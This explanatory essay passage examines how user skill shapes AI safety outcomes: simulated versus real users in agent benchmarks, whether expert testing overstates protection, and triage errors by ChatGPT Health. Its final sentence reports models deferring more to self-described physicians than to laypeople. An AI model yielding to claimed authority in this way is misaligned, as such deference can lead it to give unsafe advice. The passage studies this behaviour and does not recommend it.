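Models increasingly do whole tasks themselves, which leaves less for the user to get wrong. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM agents on three computer-based biology tasks, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. In the written study, novices had scored zero on one of these tasks, with or without LLMs.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), tested whether an agent needs a knowledgeable user. It asked agents to operate specialist biology software, using prompts with increasing biological detail to imitate users with increasing knowledge. The agents could do much of the early work, though not reliably, and more detail didn't consistently help. An expert's instructions might therefore have had little advantage over a beginner's on these tasks. Models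 available only through their developers frequently declined the riskier requests, so in those cases the protection came from refusals and filters.

Expert guidance still matters for deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The best agents met only about 41% of the criteria for a good next step. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the relevant knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint and a novice probably couldn't, so for now a lack of skill limits what people can get from these agents. A developer could remove that limit by training agents to choose better experiments, which honest researchers also want.

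Users are changing too. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists as one open question for future trials how novices can learn to get the most out of new models. In its own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site recommends repeating the trial regularly to track users' skills as well as the models' abilities. Such trials are slow, however. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says it took a team of four more than a year. The results appeared six months after the last session, when developers had already released newer models.

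Forecasts are a poor substitute for new trials. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the Active Site result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks, and the virologists' median was 40%. After learning that the real figure was 5.2%, respondents expected 7% in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since one low result with mid-2025 models is weak evidence about much better ones.

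Some changes that make AI safer for typical users would also weaken the protection that comes from novices' lack of skill. A medical chatbot that asks about missing details and states its conclusion clearly might help users reach many of the answers they missed in the Oxford trial. The same behavior would help a laboratory novice who has left out something important or can't choose between suggestions. Developers who make a model easier for beginners to use can't also rely on lack of skill to prevent misuse, so for dangerous subjects they need safeguards that work even when the user knows exactly what to ask.

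## Whether simulated users can stand in for real ones

Trials with people, such as Active Site's, are slow and expensive. Having an LLM play the user is much cheaper, and a developer can repeat the test on every new model. But a simulated novice is useful for measuring skill-dependent safety only if it omits the facts real novices omit and accepts the mistakes they accept. Researchers have compared simulated users with people in customer service and in the Oxford medical trial, and the differences were large enough to change the results.

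### How a simulated user works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each task starts with written instructions for the user, which the agent never sees. In one task the user is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know the saving either way. The instructions also describe her as in debt, sad and "very brief".

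The agent starts with different information from the user. It has a document with the shop's rules, and it can look up and change records in a database that the user can't see.

An LLM plays Davis and sends the first message. The agent replies, perhaps after looking up her order. The simulated user then writes the next message based on its instructions and the conversation so far. If Davis hasn't mentioned something the agent needs, the agent has to ask. The conversation ends when the simulated user sends a fixed stop signal.

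A program then scores the task as a success or a failure. The database must exactly match the one correct outcome, and the agent's replies must contain any information the user needed. For Davis, the only change to the database should be the return of the water bottle, and the replies must include the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. This scoring is quick and needs no judge, but an agent can pass even if it breaks a rule, for example by returning an item without asking for confirmation.

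This kind of scoring works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until no ambiguity remained. As a result, τ-bench users are unusually well prepared. Davis has already decided what she will do if she can't have both things, while a real customer might not have thought that far ahead. Other tests make the user even more capable. The instructions in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) call for an "Expert User Simulator" who knows exactly what result they want and redirects the agent if it goes off track.

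### Comparing 31 simulators with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave all 165 τ-bench tasks to 451 people in the United States, with three conversations per task. The people played the same customers as 31 simulated users and talked to the same agent, built on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most of the simulators based on general-purpose LLMs than with people.

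The researchers also built an index of how closely each simulator resembled people. It is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour:

- communication style, such as politeness and the length of messages
- how much information users give, and how early
- clarification, which covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty
- reactions to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of approach

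The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeded with simulated users and with people. The sixth compares how the two groups rated the agent in a survey after the conversation.

For each measure of behaviour, if M is the simulator's figure and H is the human figure, then

Similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, and people used them in 15.3% of theirs. This gives a similarity score of 48, where 100 means the rates are equal.

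| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
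| Likeness index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

People score 92.7 rather than 100 because the researchers compared separate groups of people, which also differed from each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable LLMs were not reliably better at playing users, except within the GPT family. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, while the small GPT-4o mini scored 72.1.

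Communication style accounts for about two fifths of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people. Without it, DeepSeek-V3.1 would score 82.2 and people 93.7. Some differences in style, such as how often an LLM uses dashes, probably have little effect on a test. The index also weights its six parts equally, although a developer who only wants to predict success rates needs only one of them. On that part, GPT-4o matched people almost as well as another group of people did (90.4 against 91.9), despite its low overall score.

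### Too much information and too few objections

Simulated users make an agent's job easier by giving complete information early. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of messages from GPT-4o acting as the user. In one task, the user wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a postcode and an order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and revealed more only when asked. GPT-4o replied in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish the task, compared with three for GPT-4o.

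Simulated users also object less than real ones. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong booking. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised, said it wasn't sure which booking was right, and told the agent to add three bags to the trip, even though the agent had just said the trip didn't match the request.

As a simulated user, GPT-4o described its problem like a skilled, well-prepared customer but accepted an error as a passive beginner might. A test with such a user could therefore miss both the harm caused by incomplete questions and the protection users provide when they object.

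Zhou and colleagues chose these conversations as illustrations, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs. The measure of reactions to errors is also rough because it counts words such as "instead" or "unacceptable" anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

The human results may also look better than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only conversations in which an LLM judged that the participant had made a reasonable effort and followed instructions. One researcher also assessed a sample of 51 conversations by hand, and considered six of the 15 that the LLM rejected to be acceptable. Removing careless or confused participants makes the rest look more like simulated users, so the difference between real and simulated users could be larger in ordinary use.

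In 70.6% of the conversations that the scoring program marked as failures, the participant thought the agent had succeeded. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the program misses much of what users care about, and earlier audits did find faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. But some participants may not have noticed that the agent had made the wrong change to their order, which would be an invisible failure. A user's rating alone isn't enough to tell which explanation applies.

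### Calibration error

A simulator can predict the average success rate well and still be wrong about most tasks, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Calibration error avoids this. Researchers sort the tasks into groups of similar difficulty, find the gap between simulated and human success in each group, ignore whether the gap is positive or negative, and average the gaps. If w is a group's share of the tasks, s the success rate with simulated users and h the success rate with people, then

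Calibration error = Σ w |s − h|

where the sum runs over all the groups.

In an invented example, 60% of the tasks are fairly easy, and the agent succeeds at them 50% of the time with people and 70% with simulated users. The other 40% are harder, and the agent succeeds at them 30% of the time with people and 20% with simulated users.

| | Share of tasks | Success with people | Success with simulated users | Gap |
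|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Harder tasks | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All tasks | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The two averages differ by 0.08, but the calibration error is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.16. A developer who compared only the averages would underestimate the simulator's error by half. They might also focus on the harder tasks, where the agent does better with people than the simulation suggests, and overlook the easier ones.

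Some calibration error is due to chance. Zhou and colleagues found an error of 0.081 when they compared groups of people with one another, so a simulator's 0.096 is a good result and doesn't mean that it is wrong by almost ten points. Sorting tasks into more groups can reveal more of the errors that cancel out within a group, but it leaves fewer conversations in each group and makes the measured error noisier.

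### Some groups are harder to simulate than others

The choice of simulator can change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four different LLMs as the user. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that changed simulators between two versions of a product could therefore report a gain of nearly nine points even if the product had not improved.

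The researchers then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant did four tasks. In the United States, the researchers compared White participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English with Black participants who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English.

| | Agent's success | Calibration error (percentage points) |
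|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 50.0% | n/a |
| Standard American English speakers | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English speakers | 39.4% | 20.3 |

Simulated users predicted the first group's average success almost exactly because their errors on different tasks cancelled out, but the calibration error was still 11.7 points. For the second group, they overestimated success by more than ten points and matched the results at each difficulty level much less closely.

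The gap in success between the two groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, AI experience and frequency of AI use. This suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't explain the gap, though self-reported experience isn't the same as AI fluency. The groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't show that the way people wrote caused the gap. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for the first group and 33.4% for the second, but only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English.

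Participants from the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34. Their success rates of 43.5% to 46.2% did not differ significantly from those of Americans of the same age. Calibration error varied more, from 15.6 points in Kenya to 18.9 in India.

Part of the calibration error comes from the study's design. The researchers defined a task's difficulty by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. The agent may have failed all five runs of some tasks partly by bad luck, so new simulated runs might also have produced some of the 30.8% success rate that American users had on these "0%" tasks. This would inflate the error for every group but is unlikely to explain why the error was so much larger for one dialect than for the other.

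Failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was responsible.

| Failed conversations with | User at fault | Agent at fault | Both at fault | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 40.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| People | 62.2% | 24.5% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

Deciding whom to blame is partly subjective, and a better agent might have prevented some of the users' mistakes. Still, a developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus on cases where the agent carried out a clear request badly. With real users, the more common problem was the request itself, which is where a user's skill is likely to matter most.

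### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical trial with an LLM in place of each participant. The LLM got the same scenario, the same two questions, and instructions to answer them with the help of one of the three chatbots. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of chatbot and scenario, 300 in total.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the results for people. Researchers couldn't correct for the difference here by subtracting a fixed amount, because simulated patients and people found different scenarios hard.

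The researchers measured this with the slope of a line relating the two sets of scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, people also did ten points better. For naming conditions, the slopes for the three chatbots were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, essentially no relationship. For the course of action, they were between 0.20 and 0.33, a weak relationship at best. With only ten scenarios per chatbot, the true slopes could be somewhat higher, but all six were clearly below 1.

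Simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one, so running a conversation ten times gave little more information than running it once. A test of skill-dependent safety needs to measure how outcomes vary between users, and these simulated patients removed most of that variation.

The difference is probably due partly to the extensive medical knowledge of an LLM playing a patient. Even when instructed to act like a member of the public, it may mention that a headache came on suddenly because it has learned that sudden onset matters.

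The same problem can affect newer tests. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two systems that advise patients on how urgently they need care. For one system, GPT-5.2 played the patient and expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its replies. The researchers acknowledge that such a cooperative and articulate patient created favourable conditions. The other system asked yes-or-no questions, and its simulated patient answered "no" whenever the medical record didn't mention a symptom. It would therefore have denied a symptom even if the record omitted it only because nobody had asked, whereas a real patient could have said they weren't sure.

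### Simulating novices and difficult users

The simplest way to vary a simulated user's skill is to change its instructions. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) pairs one general description of an expert user and one of a non-expert with the same tasks, so that task difficulty can't distort the comparison.

Agents usually made slower progress with simulated non-experts than with simulated experts, and the ranking of agents sometimes changed. On a set of easy airline tasks, an agent built on Mistral Nemo completed an average of 87% of the steps with experts and 49% with non-experts. One built on GPT-4o mini completed 70% and 61%. The better choice for a company therefore depends on how experienced its customers are. An agent built on GPT-4o did slightly better with non-experts than with experts (86% against 79%).

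The best of 20 attempts was the same with experts and non-experts for nearly all of the agents. The difference appeared in the average, which is a better guide to the chances of a customer who tries only once.

Changing a simulated user's description can alter more than skill. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) simulates people who follow an AI system's guidance in a cooking game. Its novice has low skill and high trust in the assistant, while its expert has high skill and low trust. With GPT-6 Astra as the assistant, the novice kept asking for the next step, while the expert started alone and corrected advice that came too late. Because skill and trust changed together, we couldn't tell which one caused a difference in results. Adding a sceptical novice and a trusting expert would help separate the two effects.

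*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) uses a finer scale, with five levels of expertise. Its novice knows facts and definitions but not how things work in practice. One of its simulators also gives users different personalities and has them weigh whether to answer each question, so they can deflect, reply minimally or refuse. This could produce users who are less forthcoming than Mei Davis.

Another method removes part of what the simulated user says without changing the user itself. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, replaced random sentences in the user's replies with a marker for inaudible speech. They argue that telling an LLM to be vague may also change its knowledge and goals, making the results hard to interpret. When they removed about 40% of the sentences, a small agent's success rate fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on retail tasks and from 85.5% to 74.6% on bookings.

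Omitting sentences at random from a simulated user's messages isolates the effect of missing information, but novices don't omit information at random. In the Oxford trial, people left out details that they probably didn't know were important, and those may be the details a doctor most needs. The simulated user can also supply a missing fact if the agent asks, whereas a novice may not know the answer.

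Asking more questions didn't solve the problem even in this simpler setting. Telling agents that the customer's reply might be incomplete made them ask about five times as often after a reply that left something out, but changed success by less than two points. Agents often failed to recognise which information was missing. Training them on these incomplete replies with the standard method didn't reliably help either, but a method that made them keep track of what they still needed improved results on bookings.

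Some tests limit how badly a simulated user can behave. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulates uncooperative customers, but an LLM checks that they still convey all the essential information. This makes it fair to blame the agent for a failure, but it also means the test can't reproduce conversations like those in Oxford where a patient never mentioned an important symptom.

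### Checking simulated users against people

A simulated user described as a "non-expert" may not behave like one, so someone has to check. In an invented example, a system gives a safe outcome for 95% of real experts and 70% of real novices. Simulated experts get a safe outcome 97% of the time, but simulated novices get one 90% of the time because they know too much. The simulated gap would be 7 points, while the real gap is 25.

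Some LLMs can't play a person who doesn't know something. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) required simulated non-experts who could answer that they didn't know or didn't care. Neither a Claude model nor GPT-5 would give those answers, so the paper used DeepSeek R1 and compared its choices with those of human annotators on 272 examples. Two annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 agreed with annotators 67.7% of the time.

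Those figures are close but not directly comparable, because the researchers tested DeepSeek R1 only on answers where the annotators had agreed, which were probably the clearer cases. The annotators also had a document describing what the user wanted and chose from fixed answers, so the check shows little about what real novices would say in their own words.

Experts can also judge whether simulated users are realistic. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees each described a patient with a condition they knew how to treat, then interviewed four simulated versions of that patient without knowing which was which. Such interviews can reveal behaviour that seems false to a clinician, but not whether a chatbot would help or harm the simulated patient as often as it would a real one. Evaluators with up to two years of experience were also more inclined than their senior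 colleagues to recommend the simulators for training novices.

Telling simulated users to behave more realistically can backfire. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors.

| | People | Usual instructions | More realistic instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
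| Words used in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing doubt | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | n/a | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Likeness index | n/a | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulator became less polite and gave less information at the start, as intended. But its doubt rose from about the right amount to twice that, and its predictions of success got worse. This was one experiment with one LLM, so better instructions could still work, but designers shouldn't assume that theirs do. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, for example, tells its simulated user to write briefly, disclose things gradually and vary its effort, and adds typing errors. These choices are sensible, but the results in the table suggest that such instructions need checking as a whole.

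Changing a simulator can also make it more accurate for one group and less accurate for another. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to use fewer polite words, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6.

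### Learning from real users' messages

A simulator can also learn from what people have written. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with instructing an LLM to play a user. They trained two versions of a small assistant, each by having it practise with one kind of simulator. LLM judges scored the conversations, and the training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simulator that learned from people was an LLM trained on the user's side of real conversations from WildChat.

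The researchers then asked 283 people to do a writing task with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing LLM won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so the training made no detectable difference. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58%.

Before involving people, the researchers tried giving the role-playing LLM different personas, including an impatient user who expected fast, direct answers. On a benchmark built from real requests, this raised the trained assistant's win rate against the untrained one from 55% to 61%, compared with 68% when the assistant was trained with the simulator based on real messages. Part of the improvement with personas came from starting each conversation with a real user's first message. A larger role-playing LLM brought no significant gain, but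 a larger LLM trained on real messages did.

This result seems to conflict with that of Zhou and colleagues. UserLM-8B also learned from real users' messages, but it scored only 62.0 on their likeness index. The tasks may explain the difference. A τ-bench customer has to remember a particular identity, order and set of preferences, and small models trained to imitate users often follow such instructions badly. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Suh and colleagues used open-ended conversations, in which the simulator needed only a general goal.

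People's preferences in a writing task also don't show whether an assistant became safer. A simulator that imitates WildChat's users would reproduce their mix of skill levels, so researchers who want to simulate a novice would still need to know which messages novices wrote.

### The case for simulated users

Some tests that would be very hard to run with people are practical with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 human conversations, but running each of their 31 simulators once on every task took more than 5,000 conversations. A researcher can also repeat a task until a rare failure appears. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task eight times in a row was about 25%. A person couldn't provide eight independent attempts, because they would remember the earlier ones. Simulated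 patients also let researchers test emergencies, such as a life-threatening haemorrhage, without putting anyone at risk.

A simulator that scored every product ten points too high could still help a developer choose the best one, because it would rank them correctly. Simulators may do this on some tests, but the human studies of τ-bench don't establish it, because each gave people only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a second agent and found that the ranking of simulators stayed much the same. That shows which simulators most resemble people, but not whether their scores would identify the agent that works best for people. Chong and colleagues found that rankings changed between simulated experts and non-experts, which suggests that the choice of user could matter.

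Simulators can also improve, as the one trained on real messages shows, and researchers can keep checking them against smaller human trials. Until a simulator has passed such a check for the people and tasks in question, an AI system's failures with simulated users are probably more informative than its successes. If a chatbot misses an emergency when a calm patient clearly describes every symptom, its developer has good reason to investigate. A correct answer to that patient is little evidence that the chatbot would help a frightened person who leaves out half the symptoms. Failures can mislead too, since on the retail tasks that the agent failed every time with a simulated user, it succeeded almost a third of the time with American participants.

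## Whether tests run by experts overstate protection

Simulated users tend to behave like well-prepared customers, and many of the people who test new AI models are specialists. If skill makes AI safer to use, both kinds of test will give results that are too good for typical users. The argument has three premises:

1. The people who test AI systems are more skilled than typical users.
2. Safe outcomes become more likely as skill rises.
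3. Developers and outside testers publish their figures without adjusting for this difference.

If all three are true, published figures overstate how well AI systems protect typical users.

If there are only two levels of skill, the conclusion follows from the first two premises. The test's error is the difference between the share of experts among testers and among users, multiplied by the difference between the system's safety for experts and for novices, and the premises make both differences positive.

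With more than two skill levels, a test can understate protection even if testers are more skilled than users on average. Suppose the chance of a safe outcome is 60% for beginners and 95% for both intermediate users and experts. If every user is intermediate, and the testers are 20% beginners and 80% experts, the test will show 88% when users actually get 95%. A test can't understate protection if the chance of a safe outcome never falls as skill rises and if, for every skill level, the share of people at or above it is at least as large among testers as among users.

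### Who tests frontier models

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. The late-2026 cards and outside assessments provide considerable support for the first premise, although in some of the tests nobody plays the user.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes three weeks of testing by biosecurity specialists before OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The specialists tested versions that the public never gets, including one without any biological safeguards. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes other biological tests from OpenAI's system card. In one, which used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimated how likely experiments were to support particular hypotheses. In another, the firm Sequitur Research measured how much of a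 simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own. These tests measure what the model can do, so they can't show what happens when a beginner asks it for help.

Tests based on real work can also overrepresent skilled users. In its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared Astra with another model, Sol, on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But people inside an AI company probably give clearer instructions than most customers, and they may set the agent different kinds of task.

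OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers factual errors in cases that users had flagged. These cases come from people outside the company, but only from those who noticed that something was wrong. The least fluent users in WildChat rarely reacted to failures, so a test built from complaints would include few of their problems. The card's mental-health tests use simulated users instead.

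Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos, which is the same underlying model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the system card, notes that the card includes a METR report on Mythos's capabilities. A result for Mythos can describe the abilities the two share, but it provides little evidence about the safeguards the public would encounter in Fable.

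The third premise concerns how developers report results. GPT-6 Astra's card has a section on users under 18, but none of its headings on model safety, robustness or health refers to users' skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its main biological tests by the level of capability they assess, "High" or "Critical". A section could still break down a result by skill under a heading that doesn't mention it, but skill is not one of the main ways these cards organise their results.

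Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, sets thresholds for weapons risks according to the skill of the people the model might help. But a hospital or school would need separate results for novices and experts to adjust a figure for its own users, and a threshold that mentions novices doesn't provide them.

None of this makes the published figures wrong. SecureBio reports how particular versions of a model behaved on particular tests, and doesn't present the results as an estimate of safety for typical users. Buyers and regulators overstate the protection when they read the results that way.

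### A dispute over medical advice

The second premise is well supported in programming, where skilled users caught more of an agent's mistakes. In medicine, it is central to a dispute about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing the product two days later (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with measurements such as blood tests and one with only symptoms and history. Each version had 16 variants that changed the patient's race or gender, mentioned an obstacle to getting care, or added a remark that might bias the answer. This produced 960 responses.

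The messages were laid out like exam questions, with symptoms and history under headings, and told ChatGPT Health to use only the information supplied. It had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally have asked a question first. Three physicians set the correct answers and accepted either of two adjacent letters in half of the cases.

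ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 33 of the 64 emergency responses (51.6%). All 64 were about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When the researchers later tried four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, it missed none of 128. In cases that people could safely monitor at home, it recommended more urgent care than they needed 64.8% of the time.

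In the published peer reviews, one reviewer objected that the messages were unlike anything a patient would write and that the model should have been free to answer in its own words. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their messages were complete, organised and unambiguous. The true error rate was probably higher, because real patients would leave things out. This applies the argument about expert testers to a bad result. If the product fails when experts describe the case, it should fail more often when patients describe it.

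The study's data support this only in part. Among the cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health was right 77.9% of the time with measurements and 54.6% without them, so a patient who could supply test results would usually get better advice. But in the emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough slightly more often with measurements (56.2%) than without (46.9%). It recognised ketoacidosis as an emergency in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but missed it in 5 of 16 when the message also contained laboratory results. ChatGPT Health seemed to treat some of the results as signs of less danger.

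Its crisis message for people at risk of suicide was even less predictable. For a patient who had identified a method, the message appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included measurements. In another scenario, adding measurements raised the number from 7 to 16. A careful user who adds more information can therefore lose a safeguard that a less careful user would get.

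An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the test for a different reason, saying that people are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context, not rely on a single response (Word & Brown, *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*).

### Replications with patients' wording

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether the exam format had caused the errors. In a first study, released in March 2026, they gave five models 17 new scenarios, both in the exam format and as messages like those a patient might write. The models chose the right level of urgency in 63.6% of cases with the exam format and 70.1% with the patient-style messages.

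For asthma, the answer format strongly affected some models' recommendations. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The natural messages differed from the exam in several ways at once and used different scenarios, so the evidence that a test written by experts can understate safety is weaker than it looks. In a second study, the researchers therefore gave six models the 60 original cases and changed one element at a time. An LLM rewrote each case in a patient's words without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites and had eight replaced.

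| | Right level of urgency, all cases | Too little urgency, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam format | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The result reversed, and the models now score slightly lower with patients' wording and free answers than on the exam. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn their earlier claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance, so the comparison of 70.1% with 63.6% shouldn't be treated as a general finding.

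A patient's wording did not lower scores on multiple-choice questions (84.4% against 81.8%). For these models, then, writing like a doctor offered little protection as long as the facts stayed the same. Outside an experiment the facts rarely stay the same, since participants in the Oxford trial often left out important ones.

The 50.0% figure happens to be close to the original 51.6%, but it doesn't mean that the models told half the patients to wait. Two LLM judges had to convert each free-text answer into one of the four letters. Whenever they recorded too little urgency in an emergency, the model had advised the patient to be seen that day, which the judges recorded as C, "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically advised the patient to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings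 were high or the patient couldn't check them.

About 60% of all the free answers were conditional in this way. The researchers consider such advice a reasonable opening to a conversation, and a physician who reviewed two of the ketoacidosis and asthma answers rated them safe. But a conditional plan leaves more for the patient to do. Someone with long experience of diabetes may have a ketone meter and know what a high reading is, while someone else may remember only the part about being seen that day. Neither the exam nor the replication included a person who had to follow the advice, so neither could detect advice that is safe only for skilled patients.

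The replication also supports the second premise in one respect. In a single run, the researchers added an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon the patient needed to be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant then reached 90.0%, the highest score in either study. A doctor might think to add this instruction, but a worried patient almost certainly wouldn't. A developer could, however, include it in the product for everyone.

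Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia. Their figures for the four emergency cases come from the basic version of each case. ChatGPT Health made one error on those four basic versions, which is a fairer comparison than the 51.6% from all 64 variants.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the original result. A model may identify a case as a possible emergency and still not send the patient to hospital, because it puts weight on avoiding unnecessary visits.

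Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, and R the cost of missing an emergency divided by the cost of an unnecessary visit. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of pR, and sending them to hospital has an expected cost of 1 − p. Hospital is the better choice when

p > 1 / (1 + R)

If a missed emergency and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for advising emergency care is a 50% chance of an emergency. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 9%. Two models with the same medical knowledge can therefore give opposite advice about a patient with a 20% chance of an emergency if they weigh the two errors differently.

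ChatGPT Health caught only 48% of the unambiguous emergencies in the original cases and raised false alarms in about 10% of the others. The other models that Yamin and colleagues highlighted caught 94% to 100%, with false alarms in 12% to 28%. The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health at the time. When they told it that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

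A default threshold doesn't fully explain the missed emergencies, since ChatGPT Health caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would predict at the same rate of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the product's exact configuration. But their experiment suggests that another way skilled users can get safer advice is to tell the model how they weigh missed emergencies against false alarms. Typical users are unlikely to know that the model is making this choice for them.

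### When skill makes advice less safe

The second premise can also fail for advice when skilled users trust their own judgment too much. Novices in the written biology study who deferred less to the models tended to do worse. Models also gave in more often to self-described physicians than to laypeople.

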